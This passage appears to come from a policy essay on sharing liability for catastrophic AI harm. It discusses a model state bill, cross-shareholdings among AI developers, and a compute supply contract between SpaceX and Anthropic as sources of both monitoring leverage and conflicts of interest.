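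The Future of Life Institute's model bill suggests a partial answer. It would apply to any developer that regularly does business in a state that adopts it, including one that earned more than $25 million there from AI in the previous year, and to harm suffered by the state's residents. It would also treat a company that releases a model for download as a manufacturer if the release helped cause the harm. A court could then hold Xiaomi liable, but victims would still have to collect the money. Legislators could require foreign developers to leave a deposit before selling in America. A deposit requirement wouldn't stop anyone from downloading a free model, so monitoring by American peers would work best for developers like Mistral that want to sell to American customers.

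### Rivals that own and supply each other

Some of these companies already share financial risks through their investments. Google and Microsoft bought shares in Anthropic in a $26 billion private sale. Verdict's *OpenAI submits confidential IPO filing, timing and terms undecided* (2026) reports that Microsoft has also invested $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019 and that Amazon is another backer.

An investor with 5% of Anthropic would lose about $100 billion if a catastrophe made the shares worthless, nearly as much as Alphabet's assessment in the earlier example. Cutting Anthropic's annual risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would therefore save the investor about $1 billion a year in expected losses, without any new law. Ownership might also help an inspector gain access, since a company has less reason to keep secrets from a part-owner than from a competitor with no stake in it.

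But an investor also profits when a risky plan succeeds. Suppose a plan would add $60 billion to Anthropic's value by taking business from other companies, and one percentage point to its yearly risk of catastrophe. The investor would gain $3 billion from the higher share price. Even if it also owed an assessment of $109 billion, the extra risk would cost it only about $2.1 billion a year. The investor would therefore let the plan go ahead, whereas a member that owed the same assessment and held no shares would want to stop it. The group could bar members from voting on safety rules for companies in which they own shares, but it could not easily make an investor object to a plan that raised the investor's profits.

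Supply contracts create a similar conflict. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter by capefearadvisors, reports that SpaceX sells Anthropic computing capacity for $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that runs to May 2029. SpaceX owns xAI, so one of Anthropic's competitors earns $15 billion a year from Anthropic's growth. Either side can cancel, which gives SpaceX a quick way to pressure a developer it considers reckless, a power that members of a shared-liability group would otherwise lack. If SpaceX threatened to cancel over safety, Anthropic could reasonably suspect it of using safety as an excuse to help xAI, and a regulator might have to decide whether the threat was justified.
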